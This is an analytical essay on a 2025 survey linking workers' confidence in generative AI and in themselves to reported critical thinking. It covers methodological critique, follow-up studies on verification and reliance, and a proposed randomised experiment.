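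Two other papers describe the result more accurately. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) treats the three kinds of confidence as separate predictors that differ in direction. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a workshop synthesis, states that people may disengage from critical thinking when their self-confidence is low *or* when their confidence in AI is high.

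Participants rated both their confidence in AI and their confidence in their own skills for each example. Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), a news report, wrongly treats these ratings as describing two separate groups, workers with higher confidence in AI and workers with higher confidence in their own skills. An analyst who gave 5 to both would belong to both groups.

### How much effort people reported

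Participants mostly reported that thinking took less effort with AI. They reported this most often for comprehension, which includes summarising, and least often for evaluation. The last two columns below show how much the effort rating (−2 to +2) changed with each extra point of confidence. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| Activity | Less effort | More effort | Confidence in AI | Self-confidence |
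|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 72% | 4% | −0.11* | +0.02 |
| Comprehension | 79% | 5% | −0.13* | +0.02 |
| Application | 69% | 5% | −0.09 | +0.08* |
| Analysis | 72% | 4% | −0.15* | +0.07 |
| Synthesis | 76% | 5% | −0.12* | +0.01 |
| Evaluation | 55% | 16% | −0.23* | +0.10* |

Lee and colleagues write that workers who are confident in their own skills tend to perceive greater effort, particularly when evaluating and applying AI responses. For evaluation, this mostly means a smaller saving in effort from AI rather than extra work. The average evaluation rating, calculated from the published counts, was −0.58, and one more point of self-confidence moves it to −0.48, which is still a saving. Even the full four points from the bottom of the self-confidence scale to the top would add only 0.40. In the 16 per cent of examples where evaluation took more effort, a positive coefficient does mean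 extra work.

Lee and colleagues suggest that self-confident workers save less effort because they put more into steering and judging the AI's responses. A more mundane explanation fits the figures equally well. Respondents were comparing their effort with doing the task without AI, and an analyst who can judge her own summary in two minutes has little effort to save.

With one more point of confidence in AI, the average rating for evaluation falls from −0.58 to −0.81. General trust was also related to these ratings, although it did not help predict whether people reported critical thinking. Each additional standard deviation of trust went with a rating 0.24 points lower for evaluation and 0.17 points lower for application, with smaller drops for knowledge and analysis.

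The evaluation figures cover 764 examples, 166 fewer than in the main model, mainly because participants could mark an activity as not relevant to the task. If some participants chose that option because they saw nothing to evaluate, these figures leave out the examples in which people were least likely to check.

### What participants said they did

The written answers show more clearly what participants did when they said they had thought critically. The most common check was to test the output against a clear criterion, such as whether it followed the prompt or whether the code ran, and 125 of the 319 participants described doing this. Almost as many compared the output with outside sources. A nurse, for example, checked a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines.

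Another 77 participants applied looser standards. One woman who worked in social care considered whether the AI's suggestions were feasible with the budgets and equipment actually available. Only 23 described following up the sources the AI had cited. One of them, a job seeker, found that the companies on the AI's list had no vacancies of the kind he or she wanted.

Some of what people counted as critical thinking had little to do with finding errors. Forty-five people adjusted the style of the AI's output, including a researcher who toned down an abstract because the AI had called his analysis groundbreaking.

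### Why they checked or didn't

Lee and colleagues also sorted the reasons that participants gave for thinking critically, and the obstacles they described.

| Reason or obstacle | Participants (of 319) |
|---|---|
| **For thinking critically** | |
| Avoiding bad outcomes | 116 (36%) |
| Improving the quality of the work | 74 (23%) |
| Learning or improving a skill | 13 (4%) |
| **Against** | |
| Trust in and reliance on AI | 83 (26%) |
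| Difficulty improving the output | 72 (23%) |
| Difficulty inspecting the output | 58 (18%) |
| Trivial or unimportant task | 55 (17%) |
| Lack of time | 44 (14%) |
| AI output secondary to the goal | 14 (4%) |
| Not part of the job | 11 (3%) |

Participants could give more than one reason. The two halves of the table are not directly comparable, because participants explained why they had *not* thought critically only if they had answered no for at least one example. Someone who answered yes three times may trust AI a great deal and still not be counted among the 83.

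Of the obstacles to critical thinking, trust and reliance is the closest to confidence in AI. Participants often based their trust on experience. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional, knew it could do this easily, and never considered whether to think critically. That seems reasonable for a small rewording. Others believed, with less justification, that the AI's information was always true or that its output would always match the data it referred to.

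Whether people checked AI output could depend on the consequences of a mistake and on pressure at work. A pharmacist double-checked the entries in her professional development record because a reviewer would read them and she might be suspended. A sales representative said that the risk of losing the job for missing a daily quota left little room to think about the AI's output. Both were worried about their employment, and neither case has much to do with how good they thought the AI was, so a model based on confidence alone would not explain the difference between them.

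Even people who want to check the output can have difficulty inspecting it. One participant pointed out that it is hard to tell whether an answer is right if you don't know the topic, as with some translations or mathematics. This fits the positive coefficient for confidence in evaluation. Knowing about a fault may not be enough to correct it. One woman's colleagues criticised a document that ChatGPT had helped her write, and she still didn't know how she could have improved it.

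Some workers accepted AI output by default because they doubted their own ability. Lee and colleagues don't say how many did this, but they mention one participant who doubted his ability to check grammar and another who doubted their ability to write legal letters. A bad legal letter is far more serious than a punctuation error, but both cases suggest how low self-confidence might lead to less critical thinking.

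Elsewhere in the results, the man who doubted his grammar did report thinking critically. His supervisor was younger and from a different ethnic background, so when he wrote emails and presentations with ChatGPT he always considered hierarchy, age and respect for Chinese festivals. He could therefore accept ChatGPT's grammar and scrutinise its tone, possibly in the same email. A single rating of self-confidence for the whole task would average his confidence in grammar with his confidence in tone.

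People who skipped critical thinking because the task was trivial, such as writing a social media post or summarising meeting minutes, were often using their time sensibly. Lee and colleagues still see a risk in thinking critically only when the stakes are high, because people who don't practise on ordinary work may lose the skill. They take this argument from research on industrial automation. Their survey asked about each task only once, so it can't show whether anyone's skill declined.

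### From doing tasks to overseeing them

Lee and colleagues conclude that AI shifts workers' effort from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work, and from carrying out tasks to "stewardship". They use that term to mean guiding the AI and judging its output while remaining responsible for the result.

Of the 319 participants, 111 said that AI made it easier to fetch information, while 56 said that its answers could be wrong and needed verification. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said that it tended to make things up to support whatever point the lawyer was making, so checking took valuable time. For creating documents, emails or code, 129 participants said that automation saved effort, and 48 said that constantly steering the AI took effort.

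Evaluation took less effort in 55 per cent of examples and more in only 16 per cent, so the ratings don't support reading "shift" to mean that people generally spend more effort on checking than they used to. The ratings suggest that effort on evaluation fell less than effort on the other activities, so evaluation probably makes up a larger share of the effort that remains. Even this is uncertain, because ratings such as "less effort" don't show how much effort each activity took to begin with.

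For some tasks, AI added more work than it saved. One programmer found that checking whether generated code matched his existing code and changing it to fit took more effort than writing the code himself.

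## Whether confidence causes less or more checking

Lee and colleagues state that their analysis "does not establish causation", so a manager can't conclude from it that changing her staff's beliefs would make them check more. In the next sentence, they suggest that building workers' expertise, and the self-confidence that comes with it, may improve critical thinking with AI.

This suggestion goes beyond the data in two ways. It assumes that self-confidence leads to critical thinking, but the survey found only a correlation between them. It also extends a finding about participants' self-confidence ratings to expertise, which nobody measured. Training may well help, but no participant received any, so the survey is weak evidence that it would.

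Some journalists made causal claims without any caution. Live Science's headline was *Using AI reduces your critical thinking skills, Microsoft study warns*, and 404 Media's was *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”*. The words 404 Media quotes come from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise a 1983 article about automation, and not from the study's findings. 404 Media also reports that people think less critically the more they use AI at work, but the survey's model did not include how much people used it.

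### Five explanations for the same answers

At least five explanations fit the survey's results, and several may be true at once.

**Confidence in AI reduces checking.** The analyst expects the chatbot's figures to be right, so she doesn't open the complaints report. Akgun and Toker write that, in the survey, confidence in the tool appears to substitute for evaluation. Many participants also said they didn't think critically because they trusted the AI, although people can be wrong about their own reasons. To test this explanation, a researcher could show a random half of a group of analysts a list of the chatbot's past mistakes and see whether they check more than the other half.

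**Checking changes confidence.** Suppose the analyst looks up the figures and finds one wrong. In the survey, she reports critical thinking and rates her confidence in the chatbot at 2. A colleague who checked nothing still rates his at 5. Their answers produce the negative association even if confidence didn't influence whether either of them checked. Checking can also produce this association over time. An analyst who checks twenty summaries and finds no errors may become confident and stop, so her earlier checking explains both her high rating and her lack of checking today.

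A diary could show whether confidence or checking came first, if workers rated their confidence before each task and then recorded what they checked and what they found. Lau and colleagues call for repeated measurement of this kind. They reject reverse causation as an explanation for their own results because a general habit of critical thinking is unlikely to change after one fact-checking task. That argument doesn't apply to confidence in AI on a particular task, which a single wrong figure can quickly change.

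**The task affects both confidence and checking.** The analyst has the chatbot write a thank-you note and a letter to the insurance regulator. It writes thank-you notes well, and a clumsy one does no harm, so she rates it 5 and sends the note without reading it. For the letter, she rates it 2 and checks every line. The survey's model separated only three broad types of task and did not measure difficulty or stakes. Lev Tankelevitch, one of the survey's authors, emphasised stakes in a statement to Undark for *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025), and Microsoft Research did the same on its blog.

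Checking seems to vary with the kind of output. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users. Of these, 68 per cent said they always verify factual content, while 37 per cent said the same of creative ideas. To test the explanation, researchers could have someone else rate the difficulty and stakes of each task, then compare tasks that match on both.

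Easy tasks may also have weakened the association the survey found between self-confidence and critical thinking. People are presumably more confident in themselves on easy tasks and less likely to check, so the true link could be stronger.

**Some people see themselves as careful.** A compliance officer who prides herself on being thorough rates her own ability at 5 and says that she thought critically. Both answers may express the same opinion of herself. The model adjusted for a general tendency to reflect, but participants reported that tendency themselves too. The philosophers Brown and Ellerton, in *Is AI making us stupider?*, criticize the survey for relying too much on self-reporting, but they also infer from it that AI does not harm critical thinking in people who already have it. The survey can't support this inference, because it did not measure anyone's critical thinking before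 they started using AI. If self-image explains the association, self-confidence should predict what people *say* they checked but not what they opened, as recorded in a computer log.

**Expertise can raise self-confidence, lower confidence in AI and lead to checking.** For example, an actuary asks a chatbot to explain a change in her company's claims reserves. She knows the subject, so she rates her self-confidence as high. She also notices an odd assumption, which makes her doubt the chatbot and look the assumption up. A colleague who is equally sure of himself but knows less would not notice the assumption, so he would have no reason to check it. Koch similarly warns that confidence can displace monitoring when it comes from the fluency of AI output instead of feedback on people's own competence.

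A short knowledge test on each topic would help separate the effect of self-confidence from that of expertise. If expertise is the real cause of checking, self-confidence should predict little about how much people with the same score check. A manager who wants more checking would then do better to pay for a course on the subject, such as claims reserves, than to encourage staff to be more confident.

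### Why three examples per person don't settle the matter

If the analyst doubted the chatbot on one task and trusted it on another, and checked only the first, her general carefulness can't explain the difference. Most participants described three tasks, but the model did not isolate such comparisons within the same person, because it was built on the assumption that people's baselines were unrelated to their confidence ratings. If careful people also rate themselves highly, that assumption fails, and part of the difference between people ends up in the coefficient for self-confidence.

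The two kinds of difference can even be in opposite directions. In this invented example, three people each use AI for three summaries, and a researcher counts the facts they look up.

| Person | Self-confidence on each task | Facts checked on each task | Average self-confidence | Average facts checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 5, 4 | 3 | 5 |
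| Chloe | 3, 4, 5 | 8, 7, 6 | 4 | 7 |

People whose average self-confidence is one point higher check two more facts on average. But each person checks one fewer fact for every point their own confidence rises. Chloe is the most confident of the three and checks the most overall, yet she checks least on the task she feels surest about. A single straight line through all nine tasks rises by half a fact per point, even though each person's checking falls as their confidence rises. A manager who relied on that line and boosted Ana's confidence might well find her checking less.

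A model with personal baselines gives a result between the two slopes. In the simplest linear version, with three tasks per person, the weight on differences between people, relative to differences within a person, is (1 − ρ) / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the share of the unexplained variation that comes from stable differences between people. Suppose a larger dataset had the same two slopes, the same spread of ratings and a ρ of 0.25. The weight would be 0.5 and the coefficient would be (−1 + 0.5 × 2) / 1.5, or zero, so the model would show no association despite the two strong ones in the data. The survey's main model, which is for a yes-or-no outcome, mixes the differences in a similar way but has no formula this simple.

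The usual remedy is to split each rating into the person's average and the task's difference from that average, and to estimate a coefficient for each. Lee and colleagues could do this with the answers they already have. Stable traits such as carefulness would then no longer affect the comparison between a person's tasks, but the stakes or an error found along the way still could, because these vary from task to task.

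Comparisons between people can also miss an effect. Pyae found almost no correlation between general trust in a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17). He measured each with one question, and most of his respondents were students. Even if the result holds for workers, a worker might still check less when she trusts a particular answer more.

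### When less checking is right

Even if confidence in AI reduces checking, that need not be bad. If a chatbot almost never makes a mistake when rewording an email, an analyst who trusts it and sends the email after a glance is delegating sensibly.

The survey can't distinguish sensible delegation from overreliance, because nobody assessed whether the AI's output was correct. Participants reported no critical thinking in 381 examples. If they used all of that output and 2 per cent of it was wrong, there were about 8 cases of overreliance. If 20 per cent was wrong, there were about 76, but the survey answers could be the same.

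*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, under which the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may verify less if testing the tool on that kind of work has given her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Feeling confident without that testing is not enough, and she must still review a document before filing it.

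*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) applies the same principle to students. It recommends checking every reference that a chatbot generates, but only a quarter of the items that a research tool extracts directly from a paper, since those contain far fewer errors. A partial check saves time but can miss errors. If 2 of 40 extracted items are wrong, checking a random 10 will miss both more than half the time.

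Jeanne Beatrix Law, who directs a university writing programme, defends AI use on different grounds. In a reply to the survey, republished by Potkalitsky in *Does AI Kill Critical Thinking?*, she argues that AI redirects thinking towards evaluation and revision instead of reducing it. Of 112 adult learners who used her method for writing prompts, 89 per cent agreed that it helped them think critically about their writing. These are preliminary self-reports with no comparison group, from people taking courses built around the method. They suggest at most that some ways of using AI encourage thought. The survey offers limited support for her view, since evaluation took less effort in most examples.

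Whether less checking is sensible also depends on who bears the loss from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to use AI and how hard to check it. She judges the AI accurately but values success and failure differently from her employer. In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while failure loses them 6 and 12 respectively. Full checking costs the worker 1, and the employer bears 30 per cent of the worker's costs.

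Suppose in addition that doing the task by hand costs her 2.5, and that even full checking would catch only 23 per cent of the AI's errors, each of which she then redoes by hand. The model gives these values:

| What the worker does | Value to her | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Uses AI and checks fully | 2.75 | 6.11 |
| Uses AI without checking | 3.10 | 4.90 |

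The worker does best by not checking, which is the worst result for her employer. Her confidence is already accurate, so trying to correct it would change nothing. This theoretical result shows that a worker can have good reasons to skip a check her employer would want, but it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur.

### Misplaced confidence and lost practice

The case for less checking requires confidence to roughly match reliability, which it often may not. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measured people's comfort with delegating to AI before they began a task. Those who were more comfortable finished much more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not find that output significantly more valid or complete. The published p-values imply only about 20 participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in quality.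 It also found misplaced doubt in a designer with little experience of the task and little trust in AI, who completed 63 per cent of it but rated their confidence at 1 out of 5.

Some commentators on the survey think overconfidence in AI is common. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Undark that many people who know how AI works still credit it with more than it can do. Briana Vecchione, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, has seen participants in her own research take chatbot output at face value. She considers the evidence preliminary but worrying.

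Another objection applies even when the AI is reliable. Lisanne Bainbridge made it in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the article behind the "atrophied" headline. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, automation takes over routine tasks and leaves the exceptions to people, who are poorly prepared for them because they no longer practise their judgement on routine tasks.

Each check the analyst skips may be justified by itself, but after a year of reliable summaries she may not have read any complaints report closely enough to notice when the chatbot misreads one. Better AI could make this worse, because the exceptions would be rarer and she would go longer without practice. The harm isn't visible in any single decision about whether to check, so a worker can decide sensibly each time and still lose the skill of checking.

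The evidence that this happens is mixed. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, review studies of what people can do once AI is taken away:

- Doctors who had begun routinely using AI to find growths during colonoscopies did worse without it. Their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, and the system was not generative AI.
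- Among 52 software developers learning a new programming library, those randomly assigned AI help scored about 50 per cent on a later quiz, against 67 per cent for the others. This shows a failure to learn a skill, not the loss of one.
- In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved juniors' drafting more than seniors'. On a later task without AI, the juniors showed no average gain, and the advantage was concentrated among the seniors.
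- Customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant kept part of their productivity gains when the system went down, which is evidence against a general decline.

Most of the research Riva and colleagues cover lasted minutes to weeks. These four studies mainly tested whether people could do or learn a task without AI. An analyst might become slower at writing summaries but still be good at spotting a bad one. Bainbridge's argument is plausible enough to justify some practice on routine work, but these studies don't show how much.

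### An experiment that would identify an effect

TechRadar's *Shut it all down?* proposes testing people who use AI to different degrees, including a control group who never use it at work. This would measure ability directly, which the survey did not. But people choose how much they use AI, so the groups would probably differ in other ways. The comparison would also examine the effect of AI use rather than the effect of confidence.

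To find out whether confidence affects checking, researchers need to randomly vary people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. They could give every participant the same AI summaries and the original reports, with known errors planted in some of the summaries. Beforehand, a random half would see real examples of the chatbot doing well, and the rest would see real examples of it doing badly. Separately, a random half would take an easy practice test to raise their self-confidence, and the rest would take a hard one to lower it. Everyone would then rate their confidence in the chatbot and in themselves before starting on the summaries, so that the researchers could see whether each procedure had changed only the intended belief.

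Software would record which pages participants opened and which lines they changed. Because the researchers would know where the errors are, they could measure overreliance and underreliance as well as the amount of checking. Random assignment would make the groups similar, on average, in expertise, carefulness and past experience with AI, and everyone would face the same tasks. To separate expertise from self-confidence, the researchers could also teach a randomly chosen half of the participants about the reports' subject. Lau and colleagues recommend varying topic knowledge experimentally.

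The experiment would need to be much larger to test self-confidence than to test confidence in AI. Suppose each procedure shifted the belief it targets by a full point, the effect on critical thinking matched the survey's coefficients, and each participant checked one summary. The experiment would then need about 130 people at each level of confidence in AI to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in critical thinking from 59 to 42 per cent. It would need about 1,000 people at each level of self-confidence to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 59 to 65 per cent. A smaller experiment could therefore find an effect of confidence in AI but miss a real effect of self-confidence.

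## Whether the pattern holds in other surveys and in observed behaviour

In the 2025 survey, people reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. Four newer studies give this pattern mixed support. People who doubted a chatbot looked things up more often, as the survey would suggest. Self-confidence went with more careful work on some measures, but also with turning down useful AI advice.

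### The same questions with students

Akgun and Toker put the survey's three confidence questions to 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, along with a similar yes-or-no question about critical thinking on an academic task. Lee and colleagues had asked about confidence on a task that participants had just described, but Akgun and Toker asked students to rate their confidence in general. They were also stricter about what counted as a yes, dropping 26 people who could not support their answer by choosing a tactic from a list, such as cross-checking the output, or by describing one of their own.

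The students also rated their own thinking ability, how practised they were at finding and organising information with AI, how they divided work with it, and whether they reworked its drafts. Akgun and Toker fitted a path model, a chain of regressions in which each coefficient measures the link between two measures with the others held fixed. Neither confidence (0.056, p = 0.336) nor self-rated thinking ability (0.044, p = 0.496) predicted critical thinking directly, but students who rated themselves higher on either tended to report more practice. More practised students were more likely to divide and coordinate work with the AI and to rework its drafts, and students who did either were more likely to report critical thinking.

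Multiplying the coefficients along such a route gives the size of the indirect link. The route from confidence through practice and the division of work gives 0.140 × 0.636 × 0.230, or about 0.020. The route through reworking drafts adds 0.009. The total of 0.029 is statistically significant but tiny. The students answered all the questions at one time, so the order of the steps is an assumption. Thinking critically about AI drafts may instead make students more practised.

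This doesn't contradict the 2025 survey, because Akgun and Toker merged the three confidence ratings into a single score. They merged them because students' answers to the three questions tended to rise and fall together, though only loosely. In the survey, the positive coefficients for self-confidence and confidence in evaluation nearly offset the negative one for confidence in AI. If all three ratings rise by a point, the log-odds of reported critical thinking fall by only 0.12, which moves a 59 per cent chance to 56 per cent. So the merged score would barely show the survey's pattern even if it held exactly among students.

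Two of the students' other answers are more informative. Their belief in the AI's credibility had almost no correlation with reported critical thinking (0.027), similar to what the survey and Pyae found for general trust. Self-rated thinking ability correlated with it very weakly (0.099), in the same direction as the survey's result for self-confidence. Students were also rating their thinking in general, so a student could rate herself highly and still doubt that she could write a particular essay.

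None of the links with critical thinking differed significantly between the two countries. But students are not a close substitute for workers. They may face rules about AI use that most offices don't have, and they have some reason to present themselves as careful users when answering a university's questionnaire. Students can also report critical thinking while relying heavily on the AI. Those who let its draft shape their final work were slightly more likely to report critical thinking (a correlation of 0.098).

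### Recording whether people look things up

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to record the pages participants opened, rather than relying on their own accounts. The study gave 199 people from the Prolific website six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button that opened a web search, or use any other source.

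Most of the 199 people either always or never looked at ordinary websites (as opposed to other AI tools). 82 did so on all six questions and 63 on none. People were no more likely to look when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (a coefficient of 0.02, p = 0.922).

Two beliefs about the chatbot did predict checking. The first was how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot, which is close to the reverse of confidence in AI for a particular task. Each extra standard deviation of difficulty multiplied the odds of visiting an ordinary website by about 1.5 (p = 0.007), which agrees with the 2025 survey. The second was trust in chatbots for finding information, measured by participants' ratings of four statements. Each extra standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of a visit by about 0.07 (a log-odds change of −2.72, p < 0.001).

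A drop of 2.72 in the log-odds divides a given person's odds of a visit by 15. The average shift across a group is smaller, as with the survey's coefficients, and here it is much smaller because so many people either always or never looked. Averaged over participants, an extra standard deviation of trust still lowers the chance of a visit by a large amount, from roughly 53 per cent to 33 per cent.

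The timing of the ratings makes both results harder to interpret. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude that participants brought with them, but participants rated it after all six questions. By then, anyone who had looked things up had had three chances to notice a chatbot error, so checking may have lowered their trust. Checking may also have affected the difficulty ratings, which participants gave after each answer.

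People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, which counts somewhat against this explanation, since their searches can't have exposed the chatbot's errors very reliably. That is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. Still, a participant who found two websites that disagreed with the chatbot might have trusted it less without finding the right answer.

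General trust mattered far more here than in the 2025 survey. One reason may be that this experiment's questions about trust were narrower and matched the tasks, all of which involved finding information. People also had little reason to change their approach between six similar trivia questions. An analyst who writes both thank-you notes and regulatory letters has far more reason to vary her approach, so her general attitude probably explains less of what she does.

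People who trusted chatbots were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions (coefficient 0.99, p = 0.032). Some might have counted this as checking if a survey had asked. Hardly anyone opened the links that the chatbot supplied, which made up about 1 per cent of visits to ordinary websites. Few participants in the 2025 survey described following up the AI's sources either.

### Accepting wrong answers

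Yazan and colleagues also recorded whether each participant's final answer matched the chatbot's. The table shows how the results vary with trust. The figures are approximate averages calculated from the published coefficients, for participants who saw the plainly worded version of the chatbot and received a wrong first answer from it.

| Trust in chatbots | Visits an ordinary website | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer |
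|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 72% | 59% | 28% |
| Average | 53% | 67% | 39% |
| One standard deviation above average | 33% | 74% | 52% |

Participants who trusted the chatbot more accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong, so they overrelied more and underrelied less. Because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, these two effects roughly cancelled out, and trust was not significantly linked to overall accuracy (p = 0.453). Few people would keep using a chatbot at work if it were wrong half the time. With a more reliable one, the more trusting participants would probably have got more answers right than the less trusting ones.

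Besides belief, the style of an answer affected whether people accepted it. Yazan and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". For a participant with average trust, the warm style raised the chance of accepting a wrong answer from about 39 to 52 per cent, as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in trust did. It made no detectable difference to whether people checked answers by visiting a website.

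Yazan and colleagues did not ask participants how well they could answer without the chatbot, so the experiment has no direct measure of self-confidence. The closest measure is how familiar the topic felt to them. People who felt more familiar with a topic were not significantly more or less likely to visit a website, but they accepted wrong answers more often (a coefficient of 0.42, p = 0.008). On the biodiversity question, for example, the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela instead of Colombia, and a vague memory of reading about Venezuela's forests may make that answer convincing.

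A manager might expect the opposite from the survey's result for self-confidence. One possible explanation is that knowing a subject leads people to stop after a glance. But participants rated familiarity after answering, and settling on an answer may have made the topic feel more familiar. Knowing about AI seems to have been more useful than knowing about the topic. Participants who rated their knowledge of AI more highly did better when the chatbot was wrong (coefficient 0.41, p = 0.012), although they did not visit significantly more websites.

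### Asking for advice

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured people's confidence in AI and in themselves before they did the task, so their behaviour on the task can't have influenced the ratings, whereas it could have in the other studies. Tankelevitch also worked on the 2025 survey, so this study is not fully independent of it.

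In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, 200 adults in the United States planned four events, such as a staff retreat and a dinner party. Before planning each event, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in planning it, in the AI's information, and in working with the AI. The last two ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them. Participants then wrote their plan in a text box, next to a button that would show them AI advice. Everyone who pressed the button for a given event saw essentially the same plan from OpenAI's GPT-4.

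Participants requested the advice for 81 per cent of events. An extra standard deviation of confidence in AI raised the log-odds of a request by 1.64, enough to move someone with an 81 per cent chance of asking to 96 per cent. An extra standard deviation of self-confidence lowered the log-odds by 1.68, enough to move the same person from 81 to 44 per cent.

These coefficients are almost exactly equal and opposite, as the difference model from the pasteurisation plant predicts. The match may be partly coincidental, because the model subtracts ratings in points, while these coefficients are per standard deviation. A standard deviation of self-confidence may cover more or fewer points than one of confidence in AI. Still, the model seems to describe the decision to ask for AI help much better than it describes reported critical thinking in the 2025 survey.

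Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether the effect of one belief depends on the level of the other, as claimed in some accounts of the 2025 survey. They found no sign of this, either in asking for advice (p = 0.524) or in how much of the advice people used (p = 0.112). These outcomes differ from critical thinking, so the results don't settle whether the claim is true of the survey, but they don't support it.

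Among people who requested advice, confidence in AI and self-confidence made little difference to how much of it they used. Colombatto and colleagues scored the textual similarity between each participant's plan and the AI's from 0 to 1. More than half of the plans by people who had requested advice scored above 0.8, so many of them probably pasted in most of the AI's text. A one-standard-deviation increase in confidence in AI raised the score by only 0.02, and the same increase in self-confidence lowered it by only 0.03. These differences may be small partly because the people with the least confidence in AI often did not request advice and so were left out of the comparison.

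### Noticing what the AI left out

Colombatto and colleagues removed an important step from each AI plan without telling participants. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each participant's own plan included the step, and took including it as a sign that the participant had checked the AI's output. The step appeared in 15 per cent of plans by people who saw the advice and 30 per cent of plans by people who declined it. Neither confidence in AI nor self-confidence was related to including the step, but so few people included it that a modest link would have been hard to detect.

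The second experiment, with 300 people, was better suited to finding a relationship. Colombatto and colleagues removed three steps from each plan and randomly assigned who would receive advice. This time, people with more self-confidence included more of the missing steps, by about 5 percentage points per standard deviation (p = 0.002). Confidence in AI was again unrelated (p = 0.734).

This link was no stronger among people who saw AI advice than among those who saw none (p = 0.715), so it isn't good evidence for the survey's finding that self-confident people are more careful with AI output. People without advice had no AI output to check, so the simplest explanation is that self-confident participants knew more about planning events and thought of more steps themselves. That knowledge would help them spot gaps in AI output if they checked it, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

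Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that an incomplete AI plan can make people's own plans worse in one respect. Participants who received the AI's plan included 18 per cent of the steps it left out, compared with 25 per cent for those who worked alone. Like the analyst's correct but mediocre summary, the AI's plan contained nothing obviously false, and an omission gives readers no claim to look up.

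Colombatto and colleagues inferred checking from the finished plan. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* observed it directly, but in only 20 people, all data scientists, software engineers, product managers or designers at one large technology company. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an AI agent that writes and runs code, and they thought aloud as they worked.

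The dataset did not record who had left the company, and this was stated in the instructions. When the researchers gave the agent the task with no further guidance, it made up a "left the company" column from other columns, then used those same columns to predict it. The model looked very accurate but was meaningless, and a participant could discover this only by working out where the numbers came from.

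The researchers measured expertise with 28 self-ratings about data science, covering years of experience, how often participants used each skill, and how confident they were in it. The expertise score therefore combines experience with something close to self-confidence. Four more ratings measured trust in AI and comfort with delegating to it.

Only four participants gave the agent critical guidance when they reviewed its work, and all four were among the eight with the most expertise. The others skimmed the output or asked the agent questions, except for one who refused to let it build anything. This supports the idea that careful review depends on knowing the subject, but expertise alone was not enough, since three of the eight experts also reviewed superficially.

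The results for trust don't fit the survey. The researchers classed all four careful reviewers as trusting, and the four included the two most trusting people in the study. None of the six sceptics gave critical guidance. Five of the six had little expertise, which probably explains this, since doubting the output doesn't much help people who can't tell what is wrong with it. One sceptical designer said she couldn't really pick out issues but would keep reading anyway.

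The study had too few participants to separate the influence of expertise from that of trust. The two had a correlation of 0.51, and only one participant had high expertise and low trust. The study does include people who generally trusted AI and still reviewed its work carefully.

The four participants who reviewed carefully completed an average of 16 per cent of the required work, compared with 79 per cent for those who reviewed superficially. Careful review also did not always succeed. Eleven of the 15 participants who built a model had the circular flaw in it, and none of the 11 noticed. Only two people recognised or deliberately avoided the flaw, and both were data scientists who reviewed carefully.

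The same study gives another reason to be cautious about self-reports. Participants first rated how involved they stay when working with AI, and two researchers later used the same scale to rate how involved each person had actually been. Seven of the 12 less expert participants overstated their involvement and none understated it. Of the eight experts, three overstated it and five understated it.

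Participants were rating their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap. But if less expert workers also overstate their critical thinking in surveys, and are less self-confident, as seems likely, the 2025 survey would understate the link between self-confidence and critical thinking. It would overstate the link if self-confident people tend to present themselves as careful, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

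### Which belief predicts more strongly

In the 2025 survey, confidence in AI had a larger coefficient than self-confidence. In the event-planning experiments, the two beliefs predicted asking for advice about equally strongly, and only self-confidence predicted including the missing steps. Colombatto and colleagues mention a 2022 chess-advice study by Chong and colleagues, which suggests that self-confidence may contribute more to reliance than confidence in AI does.

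These rankings needn't conflict, because the studies measured different outcomes. People deciding whether to take advice are choosing between themselves and the AI, so it makes sense that confidence in each would matter and that the two would have opposite effects. Checking comes after a person has decided to use the AI, and by then self-confidence has already led some people to work without it.

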